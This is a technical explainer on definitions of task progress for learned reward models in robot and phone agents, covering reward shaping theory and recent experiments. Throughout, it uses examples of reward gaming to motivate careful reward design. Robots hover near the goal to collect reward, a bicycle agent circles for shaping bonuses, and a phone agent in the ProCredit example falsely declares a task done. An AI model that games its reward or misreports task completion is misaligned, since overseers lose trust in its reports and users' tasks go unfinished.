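# Definitions of task progress for learned agent reward models

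## What a progress estimator measures and why the definition matters

A progress estimator is a learned model that takes a task and what an agent has observed so far while attempting it, and outputs a number for how far the task has advanced. The agent may be a robot arm folding a shirt or a language model changing the settings on a phone. Engineers use the number mostly to train the agent, which attempts the task repeatedly and earns reward when the number is high or goes up. They also use the number to stop failing runs early and to pick the best of several attempts.

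In current work, task progress has at least five meanings: the share of the time that has passed, the time left, the discounted value of success, the probability of success, and the share of subtasks that are complete. These are easy to confuse because they tend to improve together on a smooth, successful run. They diverge when an attempt stalls, fails, or takes a slower and safer path.

### Learning from reward

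At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a page of text, and takes an action. Its policy (π) is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. In current systems, the policy is usually a large neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the task succeeds, when time runs out, or when some other event chosen by the designers occurs.

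A reward is a number that the agent receives for a step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward per episode. The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then until the episode ends, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) write in *RoboReward* as V^π = E_π[Σ γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and E_π is the average over the episodes that π produces.

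The obvious reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. This matches exactly what the designers want, but the agent learns slowly from it on long tasks. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to move the wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. In one attempt, the agent reads the list of alarms and declares the task done. In another, it moves the wake-up alarm and switches off the alarm named Gym but leaves the one named Work on. Both attempts fail, so both receive 0. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, samples several attempts at the same task and scores each against the group's average, so the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If another attempt succeeds, these two receive the same penalty, even though one completed part of the task. Within each attempt,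 every turn gets the same credit, so moving the alarm counts no more than reading the list.

More steps make this worse. Useless steps in a successful run get reinforced, and useful steps in a failed run get suppressed (*Learning from Environmental Feedback*, 2026). The standard remedy is a critic, a second model that learns to predict the return from each point in the episode, but a critic has to learn from the same late reward. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested such critics on two text-based benchmarks, one for household chores and one for online shopping. They sampled several candidate actions from the same point in an episode, played each one out several times, and compared the results with the critic's ranking. For decisions far from the end of the episode, the ranking was close to random.

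Partial credit can help even when it is given only at the end of an episode. Lee and colleagues trained a model to score whole episodes of simulated robot work as success or failure, as progress between 0 and 1, or as progress in five grades. Policies trained on either learned progress score improved nearly as fast as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal. Policies trained on the learned success-or-failure score did significantly worse. All these rewards came at the end of the episode, so early feedback cannot explain the difference. A likelier explanation, which Lee and colleagues suggest, is that a useful progress score is easier to learn than a useful success-or-failure score.

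### What goes in and what comes out

A progress estimator's input can be a single image, a stretch of video, a pair of moments to compare, or variables read directly from a simulator, according to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026). The goal is usually given as a sentence, sometimes as a picture of the finished result or a demonstration, and sometimes as conditions written in code. The output may be a score for the current moment, a signed change between two moments, a ranking, or a program that computes a reward.

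The choice of input limits what the score can mean. A robot that has to put several objects in a box makes nearly the same movement each time, so a single image of the gripper closing may not show whether this is the first object or the second. The estimator needs the task state, meaning which of the task's conditions hold now, and the current image may not contain it. Video of the attempt so far helps, and video of the whole attempt helps more but is available only after the attempt ends.

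A progress estimate also depends on whose behaviour it describes. Most estimators learn from recordings of, say, a person steering the robot by remote control or an earlier version of the agent. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) write μ for the demonstrator policy that produced the recordings and π for the learner policy being trained. Their estimator predicts how many steps remain until the goal, and they freeze a copy of it before the robot starts to practise. As the robot's behaviour changes with practice, the frozen estimator still predicts the steps remaining under μ. If the human operators paused before each grasp, the prediction includes those pauses, whether or not the robot pauses. An estimate of steps remaining is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which policy will take them.

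### Five definitions

The table gives one formula for each definition, where t is the current step, T is the length of the recording, and h_t is everything observed up to step t. In the formula for the subtask fraction, K is the number of parts in the task, and C_m is 1 if part m is complete and 0 if not.

| Definition | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed fraction | t / T | How much of the time has passed? |
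| Steps-to-go | d(h_t) = E_μ[steps from h_t to the goal] | How much is left? |
| Discounted value | V(h_t) = E_π[r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …] | What is success worth from here? |
| Success probability | p(h_t) = Pr_π(the task eventually succeeds from h_t) | How likely is success? |
| Subtask fraction | (C_1 + C_2 + … + C_K) / K | How many of the parts are done? |

Steps-to-go decreases as progress increases, unlike the other measures. The formulas use the usual policies, but others are possible. For example, a discounted value learned from old recordings is the value under μ, even if its users want the value under another policy. The subtask fraction depends only on the task state and not on any policy, though someone has to list the parts and may give some more weight.

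Each definition assigns a different training label to the same moment. At step 50 of a successful 100-step recording, the elapsed fraction is 0.5 and the steps-to-go are 50. If success gives a reward of 1 on the final step and γ is 0.99, the discounted label is about 0.61. The simplest label for success probability is 1, because the run succeeded. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes this scheme, which labels every moment of a successful run 1 and every moment of a failed run 0. The subtask fraction depends on how many subtasks the robot had finished by step 50.

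Now suppose the same run fails at the end. The discounted label and the success label both drop to 0 at every frame. The subtask fraction at step 50 doesn't change. Steps-to-go has no natural value because the robot never reaches the goal, so whoever trains the model has to leave such runs out or invent a number for them. The time label at step 50 is still 0.5, and would be even if the robot had spent the last ten steps undoing its work. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, describe a real case in which a robot smooths a garment, loses its grip and wrinkles the cloth again while the time label rises steadily.

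*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) applies three of the labels to the same 1,400 simulated robot episodes, a mixture of successes and failures. A linear fit on the elapsed fraction explained about 3% of the variation in the discounted outcome. The fraction of time left, (T − t)/T, did exactly as well because it is 1 minus the elapsed fraction. A plain count of steps left is not equivalent in this way, because it isn't divided by the length of the recording. A curved fit might have explained a little more, but the elapsed fraction is a poor guide to whether an episode will fail. On mixed data, whether an episode fails accounts for most of the variation in the discounted outcome.

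### Two routes to one goal

In a small example of the disagreement, an agent takes the same first step in every episode, then follows one of two routes to the goal.

The fast route takes 4 more steps and succeeds 70% of the time, while the safe route takes 10 more steps and succeeds 95% of the time. Both routes pass the same four milestones. Failures happen only on the last step, so a failed attempt takes as many steps as a successful one and looks the same until then. The only reward is 1 for completing the task.

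Stop the agent just after the shared step, as it enters its route. On which route is it further along?

After one step, the elapsed fraction is higher on the fast route (1/5) than on the safe route (1/11). Steps-to-go also ranks the fast route ahead, with 4 steps left against 10. Success probability ranks the safe route ahead. The subtask fraction is the same on both routes because the agent has passed the same milestones. The ranking by discounted value depends on γ. The safe route ranks higher when γ is close to 1, because it is more likely to succeed, and the fast route ranks higher when γ is low enough, because its reward comes sooner.

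Each of these estimators could be perfectly accurate about the quantity it measures, so more data or a larger model would not make them agree. If only the success of this attempt matters, the safe route is clearly better. A warehouse that can retry a failed pick without penalty might reasonably prefer the fast route. People should make this decision about the task knowingly, since picking a progress estimator because it was available can settle the matter without any discussion.

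### One word for many quantities

The choice of definition is easy to miss in the literature. Zhang, Wu and colleagues write that "methods described under similar terms often solve different problems," which is partly why they classify progress models by their inputs and outputs.

A second survey, from November 2026, goes at the meaning directly. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sort 114 robot reward models by the question that each model's raw output answers, whatever its makers call it:

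| Family | Question | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | 12 |
| Absolute Progress | How far along is it? | 29 |
| Relative | Which is better? | 23 |
| Temporal Value | Which stage is it in, and how well is it going? | 26 |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once | 24 |

These families do not match the five definitions one to one. Absolute Progress includes both models that learned from elapsed time and models that use a list of remaining actions. Temporal Value is broader still, covering progress within a stage, time left and expected return. Liang and colleagues say these are different targets with different sources of error: misidentifying the stage distorts progress within it, a change of speed distorts time left, and a change of policy distorts expected return. They add that completion, time left and the chance of success respond differently to a setback.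 Suppose a robot drops a cup that it had almost put on the shelf. Completion falls and the time left rises sharply, but the chance of eventual success may hardly change if the robot is good at picking up cups.

The names of these quantities are a poor guide to what they measure. In *UniIntervene* (2026), the label called "normalized time-to-go" is t/(T − 1), the elapsed fraction, which rises as the goal approaches. The "value function" in *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) is trained mainly on t/T, with corrections around moments when the robot retries. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) uses "value" to mean progress as annotators defined it, rather than expected reward. The value model in *RynnValue* (2026) predicts the time left until completion.

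Agents that operate screens or play games have the same problem. For the phone agent in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), progress is the number of necessary sub-goals reached divided by the number needed. For the puzzle-solving agents in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), progress depends on the length of the shortest solution from the agent's current position. This is a kind of steps-to-go with a perfect player in place of μ. The main score counts the actions still needed, including fetching a key, because counting distance in grid squares would credit an agent for standing next to a goal behind a locked door.

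The question a judge model is given can determine whether its extra reward helps at all. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on text-based household tasks and had a fixed judge model score every action after the episode ended. With reward for the final outcome alone, the agent completed 72.8% of its test tasks. Adding scores for whether each action had helped raised this to 82.9%, while adding scores for whether the task would succeed after each action lowered it to 69.3%. The judge saw the complete episode in both cases, so the success question had the same answer at every step, and its scores barely separated useful actions from pointless ones. Success probability can still be a useful definition. On a shopping benchmark, the success question led to a result of 68.3%, compared with 56.8% for outcome reward alone and 71.4% for asking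 whether each action helped. When the judge could see only the steps up to the action being scored, the two questions were about equally effective for training.

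## How a progress number becomes a reward

A progress estimate affects training only after it is converted into a reward, and the choice of conversion can determine whether the same estimator trains a useful policy. Three conversions are common. A state-score reward gives the agent the progress number at every step. A difference reward gives it the change in that number from one step to the next. Potential-based shaping keeps the task's own reward for success and adds a slightly discounted version of the change. Below, p is the current progress number and p′ is the number one step later.

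### Paying the number itself

Suppose the reward at each step is the current progress, which runs from 0 to 1, and the episode ends when the task is complete. An agent that gains 0.1 per step finishes in ten steps and collects 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5. An agent that climbs to 0.9 and waits there for 50 steps collects 45 from waiting alone. Discounting doesn't help much. With γ = 0.99, waiting at 0.9 forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, while finishing on the next step is worth 1. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf, the best policy is therefore to hold the cup at the edge of the shelf and never finish.

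Designers can let the episode continue after success, so that a finished task keeps earning a reward of 1 per step. Waiting at 0.9 then earns only 0.1 less per step, and if the estimator scores the finished scene at 0.88, waiting earns more again.

Negative scores cause the opposite problem. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the number of steps to go, and a robot starts 40 steps from its goal. If it reaches the goal, it collects −39, −38 and so on down to 0, for a total of −780. If it knocks the cup off the table and the episode ends at once, its total is only about −40, so failing immediately scores far better than succeeding. The usual fix is a failure penalty, a fixed amount subtracted when an episode ends without success, but here it would have to exceed 740, and a robot that starts further away would need a larger one.

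Both problems come from where the scale places zero. Subtracting 1 from every score doesn't change how the estimator ranks situations, but an agent waiting in a state originally scored 0.9 now receives a reward of -0.1 per step instead of 0.9. Whether the agent lingers or quits therefore depends on a constant that carries no information about progress.

### Paying the change

The difference reward is p′ − p. Over an episode of T steps, the agent collects

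(p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_T − p_(T−1)) = p_T − p_0.

Every number in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to final progress minus initial progress. Waiting earns nothing. A robot that raises its progress from 0.4 to 0.7, drops the cup and falls back to 0.4 gains 0.3 and loses 0.3. It can earn the 0.3 again by picking the cup up again, but it can't end up with more than one payment for the same ground. The zero point no longer matters either, since a constant added to every score cancels in each difference. (Rewards for verified milestones prevent double payment in a different way, by paying for each milestone once.)

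The remaining reward depends on final progress rather than success. Imagine a robot holding a plug at the mouth of a socket, where the estimator gives a progress of 0.9. If the robot pushes, the plug goes in 80% of the time, and progress reaches 1. Otherwise the plug falls, and progress drops to 0.3. Pushing gives an average final progress of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, while stopping gives 0.9, so the best policy under this reward never pushes and never completes the task. The definition of progress determines the value for the held plug, and a value below 0.86 would make pushing the better choice.

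Discounting also prevents gains and losses from cancelling. With γ = 0.9, an agent that gains 0.3 now and loses it on the next step keeps 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.03, and it can do this repeatedly.

### The bicycle and the shaping theorem

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles around the starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It received a reward during the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and no penalty during the other half.

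The remedy came a year later. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. They showed that one form is always safe. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state of the environment. For a step from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task's own reward, using the learner's own discount factor γ. Every policy that is best under the new reward is then also best under the old one, and the other way round.

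Klassen's slides, which present the paper, illustrate this with a short row of states, no discounting, a reward of −1 per step and a reward of 100 at the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal makes a forward step worth 2 and a backward step worth −1, so a round trip earns 1 and the agent can repeat it without limit. Replacing the bonus with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row keeps a forward step worth 2 but makes a backward step worth −4. A round trip then earns −2, the same as with no bonus.

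The proof takes a few lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting in the best possible way afterwards. By definition, it satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

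This is the same equation with the shaped reward r + F in place of r and Q* − Φ in place of Q*. So the shaped value of each action is its original value minus Φ(s). All actions available in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen points out that this subtraction holds for any policy, not just the optimal one, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

Conversely, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may make an inferior policy the best one in some environment. Someone who knows more about the particular environment may be able to make such a change without causing this problem.

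The proof does not require Φ to be accurate, so Φ can be the output of a neural network that estimates progress badly. If the network reads the whole video so far, the state must include that history.

### What a plain difference hides

Many systems use p′ − p and train with a discount factor below 1. The two look almost the same as potential-based shaping, and the gap between them is easy to write down. Adding and subtracting γp′ gives

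p′ − p = (1 − γ)p′ + (γp′ − p).

The first term is a state-score reward scaled down by 1 − γ, and the second bracket is exact shaping with p as the potential. The loop above gained reward because of the first term. The agent held an extra 0.3 of progress for one step, which added (1 − 0.9) × 0.3 = 0.03. Ghasemipour and colleagues use this identity to explain their reward, the drop in predicted steps-to-go, which they combined with γ = 0.9.

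At γ = 0.99, the hidden term is only a hundredth of the progress number at each step, but it adds up over the episode. The discounted weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on sum to 1, so over a long episode the agent collects a weighted average of all its future progress, with the most weight on the near future. It therefore gets more reward for making progress early, whether or not it finishes the task.

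This can outweigh a true success reward. Suppose γ = 0.99, success earns a reward of 1, and the plain difference in progress is added at each step. One route jumps to progress 0.9 after 10 steps and then gets stuck permanently. Its return is 0.9 × 0.99^10, or about 0.81. A careful route shows no visible progress until step 100, when it succeeds and collects 1 for success and 1 for the change in progress. Its return is 2 × 0.99^100, or about 0.73, so the learner earns more from the route that fails. With exact shaping, the failing route would be worth 0 and the successful one about 0.37. The example is extreme, but milder versions can arise whenever a task offers a quick way to make most of the visible progress.

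### Where the episode ends

Exact shaping has one more condition, and it is the easiest to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps. As before, the middle terms cancel. If U is the episode's original return, the shaped return is

U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

The last term is the same whatever the agent does. The middle term depends on where the agent ends up, so it can change the best policy. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For any γ above 10/99, the agent does better by going to the state with a reward of 0.

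When the potential is a progress estimator, this term rewards near-misses. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and ends at progress 1, for a total of 2 if discounting is negligible. A robot that stops at progress 0.95 and waits for the episode to end receives 0.95. If its only alternative is a risky move that succeeds 45% of the time and otherwise reduces progress to 0, that move earns 0.9 on average. Stopping short therefore has the higher expected reward, even though it never completes the task.

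Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if it ends only because time has run out. The final shaping reward is then −p, which cancels everything the agent gained on the way. A robot that times out at 0.95 loses 0.95 on its last step. One that succeeds from 0.9 loses 0.9 but also receives the success reward. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the whole final shaping reward to zero, which fails because the potential of the state just before the end stays in the sum.

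Giving every ending the same positive potential is harmless without discounting. With discounting, γ^N is larger for shorter episodes, so the agent gets more reward by ending sooner, whether it succeeds or fails.

When an episode times out, the right potential for the last state depends on the learner. It should be zero for learners that treat the time-out as the end. Other learners treat it as an interruption and add their own estimate of the return that would have followed. Under shaping, that estimate already has the potential subtracted from it, so the potential should be kept.

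Under Grześ's formula, if a system has no success reward (U is always 0) and the potential is zero at the end, every policy has the same return, −Φ(s_0), and there is nothing to learn. A system that trains on progress alone therefore works only because it departs from exact shaping.

### What the definition can still change

Any definition of progress, whether elapsed fraction, steps-to-go or random numbers, leaves the best policy unchanged if there is a true success reward, a matching discount factor and a zero potential at the end. The definition still affects how quickly the agent learns, which on a real robot can determine whether it learns at all.

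The ideal potential is the value of the best policy, V*. The shaped reward then averages zero for the best action in each state and less than zero for the others, so the agent can recognise a good action without looking ahead. Ng and colleagues described ways to approximate V* from the distance to the goal or from subgoals reached. In one of their test problems, an agent collects numbered flags in order on a grid, and the potential is based on how many flags it has. These approximations resemble the later steps-to-go and subtask-fraction measures of progress.

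Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), analyzed how much an approximate value function can reduce exploration. Unlike potential-based shaping, their algorithm uses the function to scale the bonus for trying unfamiliar actions and to cap the agent's estimate of each state's value. Once the cap rules out an action as the best one, the agent soon stops trying it, and so stops visiting any state it can reach only through that action. A better approximation leaves fewer states to explore. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, for example, a good approximation rules out the half without the goal.

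By the theorem, adding a constant to the potential does not change the best policy, but in practice it can change which actions the agent tries. Adding c to every potential except the final one changes every shaping reward before the last by −(1 − γ)c. The agent starts with a guess about the value of each action. If the first reward for an action is low compared with that guess, the action looks worse than everything untried, and the agent tries all the alternatives. If the reward is high, the agent may settle on the first action it tried.

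Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect. They first tested three initial guesses and three constant shifts on a grid where the only reward was at the goal and the potential came from the true distance. Only the runs whose shift matched the initial guess found the best policy within 250,000 steps. The effect also appeared with neural networks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, with a reward of −1 per step. The agent solved this task reliably with only two of the tested shifts, and it did better with the one that cancelled the −1. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step, every upward reward shift they tried left performance near zero.

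The potential has to stay at zero at the end of an episode, so shifting it to large negative values everywhere else gives the agent a large bonus for any ending. In a version of the grid with a penalty for each step, some of Müller and Kudenko's runs got stuck going back to a square where an earlier episode had timed out.

Slow tasks have a related problem, even without a shift. The shaping reward γp′ − p is negative whenever progress rises by less than (1 − γ)p/γ. In a task that takes 500 steps at an even pace, each step adds 0.002 to progress. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward turns negative once progress passes about 0.2, so the agent receives small penalties for most of a perfect run. With γ = 0.998, it stays positive almost to the end. The best policy is the same in both cases, but with γ = 0.99 the immediate reward is misleading because it penalizes steps that make progress.

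### A current system with exact shaping

Nie, Fan and colleagues apply these conditions in *Event2Reward* (October 2026). Their model takes the instruction, the first camera image, five recent images and sometimes a goal image, and outputs a progress number from 0 to 1. They add γp′ − p to a reward of 1 for success and set the potential to zero at both successes and time-outs.

The model learns from two kinds of label. In clean successful runs, each moment is labeled with the fraction of the run that has elapsed. In messy runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators independently marked where the robot stalled, lost ground or recovered. If a cup falls, training only pushes the score after the fall below the score before it and the score after the robot has picked the cup up again, so nobody had to decide how much progress a fallen cup represents.

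Nie and colleagues tested the reward on 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of household object handling. A fixed robot policy proposed the movements and a second, smaller policy learned to correct them. All the progress models used the same shaping formula, and each result is the average success rate over five runs per task:

| Added to the success reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
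|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Averaged over the four groups of tasks, Event2Reward scored about 18 percentage points higher than the success reward alone. Robometer, a rival progress model adapted to the same 200 example runs, lowered the score by 10 points on the Goal tasks. That drop is well beyond the variation between runs, unlike the small drops on the Spatial tasks. Shaping that can't change the best policy can still make an agent perform worse, because training always stops after a fixed number of steps.

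After 30 minutes of training on real robot arms, success on three precise insertion tasks averaged 60.0%, compared with 23.3% with the success reward alone and 37.8% with Robometer. On three other handling tasks, the corresponding figures were 90.0%, 66.7% and 81.7%. Each figure is based on three training runs per task. The true success reward required by the theorem came from a person who judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

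A smaller experiment on four of the LIBERO-10 tasks separated the two kinds of label. The measure was the average success rate over the whole of training:

| Labels in the final stage of the model's training | Average success during policy training |
|---|---|
| No progress model | 14.9% |
| Elapsed fractions only | 19.6% |
| Event comparisons only | 8.3% |
| Both | 36.7% |

A potential needs a sensible scale as well as the right order. The model that learned only from comparisons in this stage was the best at giving a lower score after a setback, but its scores typically varied by only 0.002 within a run, so the agent received almost no shaping. Its result was below that of the success reward alone, but the difference is probably noise, since runs varied widely.

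Learning to rank whole attempts didn't help either. A version that combined elapsed fractions with these rankings identified the successful attempt in a pair about 95% of the time, but its progress scores trained policies no better than elapsed fractions alone, at 19.4%.

### Four tests for a progress reward

Systems like this are the exception. Gupta and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely use unbiased potential-based shaping and mostly rely on hand-designed rewards that may change which policy is best. When the estimator is the only reward, or when one of the conditions fails, the definition of progress affects what the agent learns. Four questions help distinguish the definitions.

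1. Does the best policy under the reward maximise the chance of success? A reward that passes is sound. The robot that holds its plug at the mouth of the socket shows how a reasonable-looking number can fail.

2. Does the agent lose credit when it undoes progress? A difference reward takes credit back only if the estimator's number falls when the cup does. An estimator that has seen nothing but smooth successes may keep raising it.

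3. Does the reward pay for pace? A discounted success reward already does so to some extent. In the earlier example of two routes, the fast but riskier one is worth more once γ drops below about 0.95. Designers can choose that trade-off by choosing γ. An estimator can add a further payment for speed that nobody chose.

4. Does an equally good but unfamiliar route earn the same? A robot may discover that it can slide a box into place when every demonstrator lifted it. If the estimator gives sliding a low score because it has never seen it, exact shaping only delays the discovery. A reward made of progress alone can teach the robot to go back to lifting.

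## Progress as the elapsed fraction of a demonstration

The elapsed fraction is the easiest progress label to obtain. In a recording of a successful attempt, the label at time t is t/T, where T is the length of the recording, so it rises linearly and reaches 1 at the end. An estimator trained on many such recordings learns to predict the fraction from the images and the instruction.

Its predictions don't have to follow a straight line, because similar scenes carry different labels in different recordings. Suppose one operator has the cup in the gripper at step 20 of 50 and another at step 60 of 100. The scene then has two labels, 0.4 and 0.6. Training often minimises the squared error, and the single number with the smallest squared error is the average, so the model learns to output 0.5. In general, it learns

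E_μ[t/T | h_t, the attempt succeeds],

which is the average elapsed fraction at which successful demonstrators were in this situation. (If training samples every frame equally often, slow demonstrators count for more because they leave more frames.)

When progress is defined as the elapsed fraction of a successful demonstration, the score assumes that the attempt will succeed. For example, the model scores a plug held at the mouth of a socket by how far through their recordings people were when they held it there and then got it in. The data exclude people who dropped the plug at that point, so the score doesn't measure how often that happens.

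The average also depends on where each recording stops. If the task is complete at step 80 of a 100-step recording, the finished scene gets labels from 0.8 to 1, and the model scores a completed task at about 0.9. Nie and colleagues therefore discard everything recorded after completion.

### Labels for free

The label t/T takes one division to compute and can be computed for any video of a success. Zhang and colleagues describe time order as the most common source of fully automatic progress labels. In *OpenGVL*, Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) counted more than 2.6 million robot episodes, some of them copies, on the sharing site Hugging Face by August 2025. Paying people to grade every frame of such a collection would cost far more than computing t/T.

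Reward models use the elapsed fraction, t/T, in several forms. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict t/T and reward a robot with the prediction at every step, plus a bonus when a person confirms success. *TimeRewarder* (2025) trains a model on pairs of frames to predict what fraction of the recording lies between them. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) subtracts 1 from t/T, giving a label that runs from −1 to 0, and uses this label as a potential.

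These methods all assume that progress occurs at a constant rate. If a robot spends a third of an attempt lining up a part and then inserts it in one step, the labels attribute a third of the total progress to lining up the part and very little to inserting it.

### When two moments look the same

The labels also conflict if the same scene occurs at two different times. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethink Before You Execute* with a progress monitor for robots that plan many actions at once. The monitor, trained on elapsed fractions, predicts how far the task will have advanced after the next few actions. If the predicted advance is too slow, the robot discards the rest of its plan and makes a new one.

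Elapsed-fraction labels on ordinary recordings were good enough for the monitor. Success in a simulated microwave-opening task rose from 53% to 83%, although the average over 50 tasks rose only from 91.7% to 92.9%. However, the monitor needed a running correction because its estimates became too optimistic in the harder stages of a task.

Ye and colleagues then took recordings of a short, easy task and added a reversed copy to the end of each, so the robot appeared to finish the task and then undo it. A scene at time 0.3 appeared again at time 0.7, but the label kept rising, so every scene had two labels that added up to 1. A model that sees only the current image can do no better than predict 0.5 every time. The monitor also received the step number and its own previous estimate, but its predictions still did not correlate with the labels.

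Ye and colleagues conclude that time labels are valid only if the task moves steadily forward and no moment looks like another. Stirring, wiping and driving a row of identical screws all break the second condition. Tasks with a symmetrical path, such as opening a drawer, taking something out and closing it, also break it if the estimator can't see whether the object is gone. One remedy is to label progress within each stage separately, from 0 to 1.

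*ReWiND* uses almost the same technique to improve its estimator. During training, it plays a recording forward to a random point and then backward for some frames, so that a robot that has just grasped a cup appears to let go of it. The difference is that the labels fall during the backward part, so the same scene keeps the same label and the model sees examples in which progress goes down. These examples cover setbacks in which the robot retraces its steps, but not others, such as a cup rolling off the table.

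### Generative Value Learning

A model can also estimate completion percentages without being trained on time labels. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna et al., 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which prompts a general-purpose vision-language model, one that takes images and text as input and writes text, for these percentages. For an expert's recording, the paper defines the correct value as the elapsed fraction, t/T. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main tests, received the task description and 30 frames from the video in random order. It then wrote a percentage for each frame in turn, with its earlier answers included in its input.

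The frames are shuffled because, when they came in their original order, the model tended to write steadily rising numbers however the attempt had gone, and its scores for failures followed time about as closely as its scores for successes. With shuffled frames, the model can use only the content of the images. The first frame is still marked as the first because many videos are just as plausible backwards. Without that marker, the model couldn't tell a drawer being opened from a drawer being closed.

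Ma and colleagues scored the method by value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the percentages and the true order of the frames. It is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when they are reversed. Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time does well on this measure, so VOC is informative here only because the model wasn't given the order. On 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, the median VOC was 0.12. One worked example from the same task raised it to 0.37.

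The percentages were more useful than those correlations suggest. A low VOC often indicates a failed attempt, since a robot that keeps retrying produces frames that are hard to put in order. Treating every simulated run with a VOC below 0.5 as a failure gave the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 62% when the model was asked whether the run had succeeded. Ma and colleagues also trained robots to copy demonstrations, giving more weight to actions followed by a rise in the percentages. In ten trials on each of seven real tasks, the weighted training did better than unweighted training on four, worse on two and the same on one. The two tasks where it did worse had the lowest VOC, because the overhead camera didn't show enough detail to judge progress.

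Today GVL serves largely as a benchmark for vision-language models and a filter for robot data. Budzianowski and colleagues ran it on publicly shared recordings and found vague instructions, blocked cameras and one episode in a set of 150 that went differently from the rest. They also found that newer commercial models still relied too much on frame order when the frames weren't shuffled. This may be changing. In *ARS*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried both shuffled and original frame order with the open model Qwen3.6-27B, and the original order worked better.

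Some researchers still use the method to produce rewards. *Position* (2026) does so with GPT-5 in place of Gemini. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) trains a vision-language model to put shuffled frames in order. Every 15 steps, it rewards a policy with the correlation between the model's ranking of the frames in a recent window and their actual order. Rank correlation ignores the size of each advance, so a window of tiny steps forward can earn the same reward as a window of large ones.

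### The same gain for every action

Zhao and colleagues, whose wrinkled garment showed the time label rising through a setback, worked out what the label does to training. Some robot policies learn from recordings in which a marker shows whether the next stretch of actions was better than most. To set the marker, engineers compare progress at the start of the stretch with progress H steps later. With raw time labels, the gain is

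(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T.

The gain over a stretch of H steps is H divided by the recording's length, so it doesn't depend on the current step t. If H is 50, every stretch of a 500-step recording gains 0.10, whether the robot is smoothing the cloth or losing its grip on it, and every stretch of a 1,000-step recording gains 0.05. Marking the top 20% of stretches as good would therefore select every stretch of the fastest recordings, including the slips, and none from the slower, more careful ones.

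A model trained on the labels can partly avoid this problem because it averages over recordings. If the cloth is wrinkled early in most recordings, the model may give wrinkled cloth a low score whenever it appears. But it may also learn to use the garment's colour or the operator's speed to predict differences between labels.

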